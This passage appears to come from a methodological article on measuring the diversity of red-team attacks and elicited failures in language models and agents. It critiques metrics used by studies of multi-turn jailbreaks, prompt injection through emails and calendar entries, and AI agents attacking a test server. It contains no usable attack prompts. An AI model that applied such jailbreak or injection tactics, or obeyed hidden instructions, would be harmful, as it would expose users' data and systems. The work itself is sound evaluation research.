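Suppose a user in Conversation P sets up a role-play (R), asks for a definition (D) and then asks for a list (L). Conversation Q has the same three messages in reverse order. The three messages' embeddings are at right angles to each other, so any two different messages are at a distance of 1. P and Q have the same average embedding, so the distance between their averages is 0.

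An alignment goes through both conversations in order. At each point it either pairs two messages, at a cost equal to their distance, or skips one message at a fixed cost, here 0.5. The distance between the conversations is the lowest possible total. To find it, let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i messages of P with the first j messages of Q. Then

C(i, j) = min { C(i − 1, j − 1) + d(pᵢ, qⱼ), C(i − 1, j) + 0.5, C(i, j − 1) + 0.5 }

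where d(pᵢ, qⱼ) is the distance between message i of P and message j of Q. Filling in the cells from the top left gives:

| | Start | L | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **R** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **L** | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The total distance, 2, is in the bottom right corner. One way to reach it is to pair the two requests for a definition and skip the other four messages. Skipping all six messages would give the maximum distance of 3, so the distance is 0.67 of the maximum.

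Comparing P and Q turn by turn also gives 0.67, because the first and last messages differ and the middle ones match. The two methods come apart when one conversation is longer. Let Conversation S be the same as P but with an unrelated greeting at the start:

| Pair | Average embeddings | Turn by turn | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (same messages, reversed) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P and S (greeting added) | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

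The greeting shifts every later message by one position, so the turn-by-turn comparison finds no matches. Alignment skips the greeting and pairs the remaining messages.

The skip penalty acts as a similarity threshold, because the method pairs two messages only if their distance is less than the total penalty for skipping both. With a penalty of 0.1 per skip, it would treat two rewordings 0.3 apart as unrelated. A related method, dynamic time warping, lets one message match several in a row, so an attacker that repeats a request three times doesn't increase the measured diversity. Similarities derived from either method can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, so researchers have to check for them before computing a Vendi score.

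### The per-turn score

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, compare conversations turn by turn. Their attacker has several conversations on each topic. For each topic and turn, they take the attacker's messages from every conversation that reached that turn and compute the mean of

(1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)) / 2

over all pairs. They average the result over turns and then over topics. The division by two puts the score between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.2 corresponds to a mean cosine distance of 0.4.

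Suppose three conversations on one topic contain two, three and four attacker messages. All pairs are 0.2 apart at the first turn and 0.4 apart at the second. Only two conversations reach the third turn, where they are 0.9 apart. The fourth turn is excluded because it has only one message. The score averages half the distance at each turn, which gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.45)/3 = 0.25. If every pair had equal weight, it would be 0.19. A few long conversations can therefore strongly influence the score.

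Those long conversations are also a biased sample. When Xiong and colleagues train their attacker, each conversation ends as soon as the attack succeeds or after five turns. If the scored conversations end the same way, their later turns come only from attacks that had not yet succeeded.

The per-turn score also doesn't depend on which messages belong to the same conversation. An attacker might have two opening messages and two closing messages, with all four embeddings at right angles to one another. It could use two fixed scripts twice each, or it could have four conversations that combine every opening with every closing. Each turn contains the same messages in both cases, so the score is 0.33 for both. A researcher can tell the two sets apart by averaging the similarity of each pair of conversations over the turns and computing the Vendi score of the resulting matrix. The Vendi score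 is 2.00 for the repeated scripts and 2.83 for the four combinations.

On HarmBench, TROJail scored 0.201 for diversity and succeeded on 93.8% of topics within three attempts. When Xiong and colleagues added a diversity reward to its training, the score rose to 0.248 and the success rate was 93.0%. Some increase was to be expected because the reward included embedding similarity, but the result still suggests that an attacker can vary its messages more and succeed almost as often.

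### Do different plans lead to different conversations?

X-Teaming plans its attacks before starting a conversation. For each topic, a language model writes 50 plans in five sets of ten, receiving the earlier plans as input for each new set. Each plan specifies a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the turns. Another language model then carries out ten randomly chosen plans and adapts its messages to the target's replies.

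Rahman and colleagues measured the variety of ten random plans per topic by embedding their personas, contexts and approaches. In the example they print, the plans for one topic had an average diversity of 0.82. The personas included a technology journalist, a psychologist and a drama teacher. The average over all the topics they measured was lower, at 0.702. They also compared three successful attacker queries for each of 40 topics, and did the same for ActorAttack, an earlier system that approaches a topic through people or things connected with it:

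| | Plans | Attacker queries |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 0.702 | 0.466 |
| ActorAttack | 0.278 | 0.288 |

X-Teaming's plans were 2.5 times as diverse as ActorAttack's, but its queries were only 1.6 times as diverse, so some of the variety in the plans may not have carried over into the conversations. But X-Teaming's drop from 0.702 for plans to 0.466 for queries is hard to interpret, because the two scores describe different kinds of text. The plan embeddings cover the parts that the planner varied by design. The queries are all about one topic, which tends to bring their embeddings closer together even if the attacker follows its plans.

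Running each plan several times would directly test how much the plans shape the conversations. Suppose two conversations based on the same plan are 0.42 apart on average, and two based on different plans are 0.47 apart. Changing the plan then adds only 0.05 to the average distance. If the same-plan distance were 0.15 instead, the plans would clearly be shaping the conversations.

The success rates offer only indirect evidence. Against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming succeeded on 70.7% of topics with ten plans and 97.6% with forty. But using forty plans also means making four times as many attempts, which could explain some of the gain. Running ten plans four times each would show how much of it came from variety.

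Two later comparisons of X-Teaming and ActorAttack used the per-turn score. On HarmBench, Xiong and colleagues found 0.238 for X-Teaming and 0.237 for ActorAttack. Song and colleagues compared only conversations on the same topic, without erasing topic, and found 0.248 and 0.135. If the original diversity figures are ordinary cosine distances, halving them gives 0.233 and 0.144. All three studies then nearly agree on X-Teaming but disagree on ActorAttack. All three used MiniLM models, so the disagreement probably comes from how each team ran ActorAttack. An attacker's published diversity score may not hold when another team runs the attacker with a different language model, target or turn limit.

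### Phase sequences in 400 agent runs

Comparing agent runs as sequences of labelled actions avoids the need to process long tool outputs or compute embeddings. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable test server 100 times each. The server offered a web shop, a remote-login service and a file server. At each step, the model gave its reasoning, a command and a label for the current phase, such as reconnaissance or an attack on one of the services. A program then ran the command and returned the output. Each attack lasted up to 25 steps.

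The diversity ratio is the number of different phase sequences divided by the number of runs:

| Model | Diversity ratio | Average steps | Runs that broke into all three services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.48 | 16.2 | 85 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 0.69 | 11.8 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 24.0 | 56 |

Erdem excludes Claude's ratio from the comparison between models. Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3, and a higher temperature makes output more random. Server errors at Anthropic also cut 39 of Claude's runs short. Among the other three models, the ratio ranged from 0.48 to 0.98.

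Longer runs have more chances to differ, so the step limit might have inflated GPT-4o-mini's ratio. The model reached the limit in 23 runs without breaking into every service. Erdem therefore looked only at the 56 fully successful runs and found 56 different sequences, a ratio of 1.00. He concludes that truncation does not explain the diversity.

This check is weaker than it appears. GPT-4o-mini reached the step limit in 72 runs, and the check removed only those that failed, keeping the 49 that were among the 56 successes. Having fewer runs also makes repeats less likely. Cutting every run to its first ten steps and counting again would be a better test. But length can't explain the whole ranking, because qwen's runs were shorter than Gemini's and still more varied.

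A ratio close to 1 also doesn't require many strategies. A hundred random sequences of ten coin flips would contain about 95 different ones. The phase sequences include repeated labels, so a run with one extra scan counts as new. Consider four runs:

- scan, web, login, files
- scan, scan, web, login, files
- scan, web, web, login, files
- scan, files, web, login

All four sequences are different. Merging consecutive repeats leaves two distinct sequences, and ignoring order leaves one. Reporting all three counts would show whether the variety comes from the number of repetitions, the order of the phases or the choice of targets.

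The program that ran the commands also influenced the sequences, because its instructions listed the phases in a suggested order and it told a model to move on after three consecutive steps attacking the same service. The models labelled their own phases, so a mislabelled step could create a new sequence without any change in behaviour.

Erdem also calculated the entropy at each step, which shows where the runs diverge. For Claude, it stayed near zero through the first nine steps and reached 4.84 at step 13, after the successful runs had broken in. For GPT-4o-mini, it was already 2.75 at step 4 and 4.56 at step 6. A single ratio for the whole run can't distinguish an attacker that varies how it breaks in from one that varies only what it does after breaking in.

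### When a different order is a different approach

The order of an agent's steps matters when one step changes what a later step can do. If an agent scans two unrelated services, swapping the scans makes no meaningful difference. In the 400 runs, the file server held a file of login credentials. An agent could try these on the remote-login service only if it found them before finishing with that service.

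GPT-4o-mini started with the file server in 82% of its runs and reused the credentials in 49%. Qwen did so in 63% and 57% of its runs, respectively. Claude and Gemini attacked the web shop first and never reused the credentials. The order probably isn't the only cause of this difference. Erdem notes that qwen kept its full history while the program trimmed the cloud models' histories, and that GPT-4o-mini ran for more steps. Even so, going to the file server first opened a route that the other order closed, so it is reasonable to count the two orders as different approaches.

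Earlier messages can affect later ones in conversations too. Xiong and colleagues inserted messages of varying harmfulness at the start or middle of existing attacks and kept the other attacker messages fixed. Moderately harmful insertions made the final reply more harmful on average, but the most harmful ones, which triggered refusals, made it much less harmful. Moving a blunt request from the end of an attack to the beginning could therefore turn a success into a failure without changing the average embedding of the attacker's messages.

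A tester can check whether the order of steps matters in a particular case by swapping them and repeating the attack. If the success rate and the result stay the same over enough repetitions, the two orders can count as one approach.

### Variation that the attacker did not choose

The target's replies can affect measured diversity even when they are left out of the embedding. X-Teaming reads each reply before it writes the next message, so a chance difference in an early reply can make two conversations diverge. CoFiBreak writes all its messages in advance, so the replies can't affect them. When the two systems are compared, the target's randomness therefore affects only X-Teaming's measured diversity.

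Rahman and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, which makes its replies more repeatable but may differ from ordinary use. Replaying a fixed list of attacker messages several times measures the target's contribution more directly. The attacker's text is identical each time, so any difference between the records comes from the target.

An agent's environment can lower or raise the diversity of its runs. Of the 1,135 calls to Claude in the 400-run study, 91 failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Erdem describes 32 of the resulting runs as trivially identical, each with a scan followed by two errors. Without those runs, Claude's diversity ratio would be about 0.4 instead of 0.28. A slow network or a command that times out could raise diversity by forcing an agent to try something else.

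To compare agents, a team should therefore restore the environment to the same state for every run, record outages and timeouts separately from the agent's own actions, and alternate the agents over the same period. In the 400-run study, each model ran in its own block of hours, so the overload affected only Claude.

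## Measuring elicited failures separately from attacks

Most of the scores so far describe attacks. The same measures also apply to elicited failures, the unwanted responses or actions that attacks produce, and the results can be completely different.

In a hypothetical example, two attackers each make 100 successful attacks. The first uses ten tactics ten times each, and every attack makes the target reveal the same password. The second uses the same role-play every time but elicits ten different failures, ten times each, including revealing a password, deleting a file and insulting the user.

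| | Effective number of tactics | Effective number of failures | Average of the two | Combinations of tactic and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Second attacker | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |

Neither effective number determines the other. Averaging them or counting combinations hides the difference between the attackers, which matters because a developer would respond to the two results differently. Moving the password out of the target's reach would stop every attack by the first attacker, but would prevent only one in ten of the failures elicited by the second. For the second, it might be better to train the target to resist the role-play.

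### Conditional entropy

Even together, the effective numbers of tactics and failures don't show which tactics cause which failures. Suppose an attacker uses ten tactics equally often and causes ten failures equally often. Both effective numbers are 10 whether each tactic always causes a different failure or every tactic causes all ten.

A table of tactics against failures separates the two possibilities. Here is a smaller example, again with 100 successful attacks:

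| | Reveals a password | Deletes a file | Insults the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| False claim of authority | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Change of format | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Conditional entropy measures the variety of failures that is left once the tactic is known. To calculate it, take the entropy of the failures within each tactic and average these entropies, weighting each tactic by its share of the attacks:

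H(failure | tactic) = Σ pₜ H(failures from tactic t)

Role-play leads to two failures equally often, so its entropy is ln 2 = 0.693. Each of the other two tactics always leads to one failure, so its entropy is 0. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277. Taking the exponential gives an effective number of 1.32 failures when the tactic is known, compared with 2.59 over the whole table. Knowing the tactic removes most of the uncertainty about which failure will occur.

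In the example with ten tactics and ten failures, the exponential is 1 if each tactic causes only its own failure and 10 if every tactic causes all ten.

The same calculation in the other direction gives the effective number of tactics given the failure. In the table it is 1.47, because two tactics can make the model reveal the password and only one leads to each of the other failures. This number helps in planning repairs, since a failure that many tactics can cause may survive a repair aimed at one of them.

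Estimates of conditional entropy tend to be too low in small samples. A tactic with one success has an estimated entropy of 0 however many kinds of failure it could cause, and a tactic with two successes can show at most two kinds. An attacker whose many tactics rarely succeed can therefore seem to elicit only one kind of failure with each tactic. A fair comparison between attackers needs similar numbers of successes per tactic.

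### The version for embeddings

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, extend conditional entropy to embeddings, so that it needs no labels. They compute one similarity matrix for the prompts and another for the outputs, then multiply the two matrices entry by entry. Two items are now similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. The score is

exp( H(product matrix / n) − H(prompt matrix / n) )

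where H is the entropy of the eigenvalues, as in the Vendi score.

Suppose six attacks have the similarity matrix of Set A, which has three rewordings of each of two requests. If the responses echo the attacks and so have the same matrix, their Vendi score is 2.66, but their conditional score is only 1.20 because most of their variety came from the attacks. If the responses had the matrix of Set B instead, their Vendi score would be 4.35 and their conditional score 1.97.

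Jalali and colleagues tested this separation with pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts asked only for "an animal", both the Vendi score and the conditional score rose with the number of kinds. When the prompts named the animal, the Vendi score still rose, but the conditional score rose only slightly.

The embedding version gives an attacker with very varied attacks a low conditional score, even if the failures are varied too. If the embeddings of all the attacks are at right angles to each other, the product matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whatever the responses are, so the conditional score is 1. Wu and Farnia (2026) also point out in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* that the embedding version isn't the average of the entropies for each prompt, so it can't be interpreted as simply as the labelled version.

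It also needs far more data than most red-team sets contain. If prompt and output embeddings each have 512 dimensions, the product matrix can have 512 × 512 = 262,144 non-zero eigenvalues. In Jalali and colleagues' tests, the ordinary conditional score had not settled at 25,000 samples, while an order-2 version and a truncated version settled before 15,000. A table of labels is the better choice for a few hundred successes.

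The target's settings also affect these scores. Wu and Farnia gave the open model OLMo the first few tokens of texts from its training data and scored the continuations. The effective number of continuations given the opening was 219 when the model always chose the most likely token and 297 when it sampled from its full probability distribution. A comparison of two attackers should therefore use the same sampling settings for the target, because otherwise a difference in the diversity of the failures may come from those settings.

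### Response, description or consequence

A researcher can score the target's full response, a short description of what went wrong, or the consequence in the target's environment.

Full responses are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because they usually repeat the topic of the request. Replies about fifty different crimes will have varied embeddings even if the target model made the same mistake each time. Comparing several responses to the same request reduces this problem.

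Standard openings and warnings make responses look more similar than their content is. Some attacks increase this effect by prompting the target to begin with a fixed phrase of agreement. If the embedding model uses only the first few hundred tokens, the opening also makes up a larger share of the embedded text. Some embedding models also place longer texts closer together.

A language model can reduce each response to a short description of the failure, such as "revealed a customer's address" or "gave a dangerous dose". This removes the boilerplate and much of the effect of length. The researcher should tell the model to leave out the attack tactic, because otherwise "revealed an address during a role-play" and "revealed an address after a false claim of authority" could count as two failures. The model may also word the same failure in several ways, so the researcher has to merge descriptions,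 which causes the same problems as merging tactics.

Failures can be classified by their consequences. When the target is an agent, a program can often check what changed, such as whether the agent sent an email, moved money or deleted a file. This is the most reliable option because the result doesn't depend on how the agent described its actions. It misses failures that change nothing outside the conversation, such as dangerous advice. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the consequences, since emailing a stranger and emailing a colleague could count as one consequence or two.

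Whichever option the researcher chooses, failure diversity is not very informative when a benchmark supplies the topics. If success means producing the requested content, the number of different failures equals the number of topics on which the attacker succeeded. Two attackers that succeed on all 100 topics in a benchmark therefore have the same failure diversity. The measure is more useful when attackers choose their own goals, or when a judge records exactly what the target did wrong within each topic.

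### All attacks or only the successful ones

Failure diversity should cover only successful attacks, because a score that includes refusals can mostly reflect the success rate. Suppose the average distance is 0.05 between two refusals, 0.6 between two harmful responses, and 0.9 between a refusal and a harmful response. In a large set, the mean pairwise distance is 0.21 if 10% of attacks succeed and 0.61 if 50% do, even though the harmful responses are equally varied in both cases.

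The variety of attacks can reasonably be measured over all attacks, to show the range of what the tester tried, or over only the successful ones, to show the range of what worked. An attacker that tries ten tactics equally often and succeeds with only one has an effective number of 10 for its attempts and 1 for its successes.

A diverse attacker can still have a low success rate. In Song and colleagues' comparison, TROJail was the most diverse of the earlier attackers, but it succeeded on only 11.0% of topics against Claude Opus 4.6 within ten attempts.

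Like *PersonaTeaming*, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measures diversity only among successful attacks, using their mean cosine similarity. In one training set-up, adding a diversity term made the successful attacks more varied and raised the success rate on unfamiliar kinds of goal, but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. In another, the term made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded on familiar goals. A diversity score from the second set-up would describe only the few attacks that still worked, so it should be reported with the success rate.

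Restricting a score to successes can even reverse a conclusion. The attackers in Tava's three runs lost more than a third of their within-topic distance during training. But the tactic labels of their successful attacks give these effective numbers:

| | Successful attacks | Effective number of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 20 | 2.2 |
| First three updates | 541 | 3.8 |
| Last three updates | 5,616 | 3.0 |

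The trained attackers were less varied than they had been in the first updates but more varied than the untrained attacker. This is because the untrained attacker rarely succeeded, and 19 of its 20 successes used one of two tactics. Twenty successes are too few for a firm comparison. The untrained attacks were also on different topics from the later ones, and the figures pool three runs that ended with different mixes of tactics. Even so, whether training appears to reduce variety clearly depends on the baseline and on whether only successes are counted.

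### Methods and consequences in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (October 2026) scores attacks and failures from the same runs. Its attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails or calendar entries. Each test specifies what consequence to cause, how to disguise the instructions and where to put them. A test succeeds only if the consequence occurs and the agent's trajectory links it to the hidden instructions.

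The paper defines separate diversity scores for types of consequence, injection methods and injection sources. It reports the scores for methods and consequences, using four language models as the attacker:

| Attacker model | Normalised entropy: methods | Normalised entropy: consequences | Gini-Simpson: methods | Gini-Simpson: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.775 | 0.903 | 0.674 | 0.736 |
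| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.768 | 0.593 | 0.663 | 0.475 |

The method scores are almost the same for all four attackers, but the consequence scores differ widely. The order-2 effective number is 1 / (1 − Gini-Simpson index). By this measure, every attacker had about three effective methods, while the effective number of consequences ranged from 1.9 for Flash-Lite to 3.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A tester who measured only methods would have missed how narrow Flash-Lite's results were.

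The success rate would not have revealed it either. On AgentDyn, one of the two benchmarks, Flash-Lite had the highest success rate of the four against the main target, at 42.3%.

Across the four attackers, the correlation between method diversity and consequence diversity is 0.03 for normalised entropy and 0.37 for the Gini-Simpson index. Four attackers are far too few to estimate a correlation, and their method scores hardly vary. These results show that the two kinds of diversity can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens.

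The scores also depend on how the paper counts vulnerabilities. Each unique combination of consequence, method and source counts once, so a consequence's share reflects how many combinations of method and source led to it, not how often it happened. If an attacker reaches one consequence through ten different methods, that consequence gets ten entries, but repeating a single combination a hundred times adds only one.

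The types of consequence must also be broad. If each pair of scores describes one pooled set of vulnerabilities, the two consequence scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash are compatible only if there were five types, yet this attacker caused 43 separate consequences. A finer list of types could change the ranking of the attackers.

Those 43 consequences come from a test in which the researchers also added defences to the target:

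| Defence | Consequences | Methods | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 6 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 40 | 6 | 89 |
| PI-Guard | 38 | 6 | 84 |
| MELON | 37 | 6 | 78 |

All six methods still worked under every defence, so a count of successful methods would have shown no effect. The count of consequences fell by three to six. The paper reports one count for each defence, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

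### Five clusters of responses

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, measured diversity only in model responses. Several earlier attacks add text to a request to make the target begin its answer with a fixed phrase. Their attack, NTA, instead searches for any response that a safety classifier labels harmful. They expected this to produce a wider range of responses.

To check, they embedded the harmful responses elicited by NTA and three earlier attacks and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They used k-means to group each attack's responses into five clusters. NTA's responses were more spread out, and they interpret this as evidence of a broader range of harmful behaviour.

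The clusters can't support that interpretation, because k-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, and Huang and colleagues set it to five for every attack. The spread of points in the plot is also weak evidence, since t-SNE can change the distances between groups and their apparent sizes.

The attacks also succeeded at very different rates. Against Qwen3-8B, one judge scored NTA as successful on 97 of 100 AdvBench requests and GCG, one of the earlier attacks, on 27. If all the successes are in the plot, NTA has more points and covers more topics, so its responses would probably spread more widely even if the target failed in the same way each time. A better test would use only requests on which both attacks succeeded, with the same number of responses to each.

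Huang and colleagues also report three measures of word overlap for responses from Qwen3-8B. Two are based on the share of distinct word sequences, so higher values mean more variety. The third is Self-BLEU, which falls as variety increases.

| Attack | Distinct n-grams | Averaged distinct n-grams | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| AdvPrefix | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
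| COLD-Attack | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GCG | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

NTA does best on all three. Its larger number of successes probably doesn't explain this, because larger sets tend to score as less varied on these measures. But word overlap doesn't measure how many kinds of failure there were. AdvPrompter has the second-highest share of distinct word sequences and the worst Self-BLEU, so even the wording measures rank the methods differently. Huang and colleagues note that attacks aimed at a fixed phrase often make the target produce meaningless repetition. This would lower the scores of those attacks, but it wouldn't mean they elicited a narrower range of harm.

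### False variety from the failure judge

Any score for successful attacks depends on the judge used to decide which ones succeeded, and success rates can vary widely between judges. For ECLIPSE, another attack in Huang and colleagues' comparison, the success rate against Llama 3 8B was 71% with GPT-4o as the judge, 52% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A diversity score would cover a different set of responses under each judge.

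False alarms are especially harmful when counting kinds of failure, because harmless responses can be flagged for many unrelated reasons. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed and all cause the same failure. The judge flags all 50, but also 2% of the 950 harmless responses, or 19. If each of those 19 gets a different description, the apparent number of kinds of failure rises from 1 to 20, and the effective number rises from 1 to 4.1.

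The error is worse for a safer target. If only ten attempts had really succeeded, the same judge would flag about 20 harmless responses, and the effective number would be 13.9. The target that failed less often would seem to have much more varied failures. An order-2 effective number rises only to 1.9 in the first case because it gives less weight to rare kinds, but this also reduces the weight of rare failures that are real.

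A judge can also miss a whole kind of failure. A classifier trained to detect offensive language may miss a leaked address, which makes the failures look less varied than they are. The classifier in Tava's experiment could process only 2,048 tokens, so the software sometimes shortened an answer before judging it and might have missed harmful content near the end of a long one.

A judge's errors may also depend on the tactic. If the judge tends to mistake violent fiction for harmful instructions, role-play will appear to work more often than it does, and a tactic that never works could be counted as successful. Tava acknowledges that bias in his classifier may have contributed to the shift towards hypothetical framing among the successes.

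The most efficient check is to have people read every failure that appears only once or twice. In the example above, they would read 19 of the 69 responses that the judge flagged, which would remove all the false variety. A team can also repeat each rare attack to see whether the failure happens again. For agents, rule-based checks can confirm the result. *ASPIRE* uses a language model to help interpret ambiguous cases, but it confirms a vulnerability only if the rule-based checks also pass. None of these checks finds failures that the judge missed, so the team should also read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed as harmless.

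### Which diversity should be reported?

Arguably, only the failures matter. Users are harmed by what a system does, whatever tactic led to it. An attacker can also inflate its input diversity with changes that make no difference to the target. On this view, the first attacker at the start of this section found one problem and the second found ten.

Failure diversity is undefined when nothing fails. In the main ASPIRE experiments, the three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests, which was too few successes for the paper to include them in its diversity analysis. A developer whose target resists every attack still needs to know whether the test consisted of a thousand different attacks or a thousand copies of one, and only the diversity of the inputs can show this.

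Inputs also matter if a repair works against only some tactics. A developer might train a target to refuse when a role-play asks for a password, but the target might still reveal it to someone who falsely claims authority. Evidence is mixed on whether a repair against one tactic protects against others. In the study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, training on two templates left the target weaker against an unfamiliar family of attacks, whereas Ball and colleagues' results suggest that some tactics exploit a shared weakness. A team can test this by repairing the target with attacks that use one tactic and then repeating the attacks that use the others. If they all stop working, the tactics probably exploited the same weakness, and the number of tactics matters less for that repair.

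Reporting both kinds of diversity with the success rate is best practice. With more numbers, a team has more chances to highlight a favourable one, so it should choose its categories and main measures before comparing attackers. The extra work is modest once each successful attack has a tactic label and a failure label, because every number below comes from the same table.

Suppose the attacker in the three-by-three table had tried ten tactics 100 times each, and its 100 successes were the only ones. The report could then contain:

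| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Effective number of tactics, all attacks | 10 |
| Effective number of tactics, successful attacks | 2.87 |
| Effective number of failures | 2.59 |
| Effective number of failures, given the tactic | 1.32 |
| Effective number of tactics, given the failure | 1.47 |

The drop from 10 to 2.87 reflects the seven tactics that never worked. This is useful but limited evidence of resistance, because a tactic that fails in all 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of almost 3%, at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.
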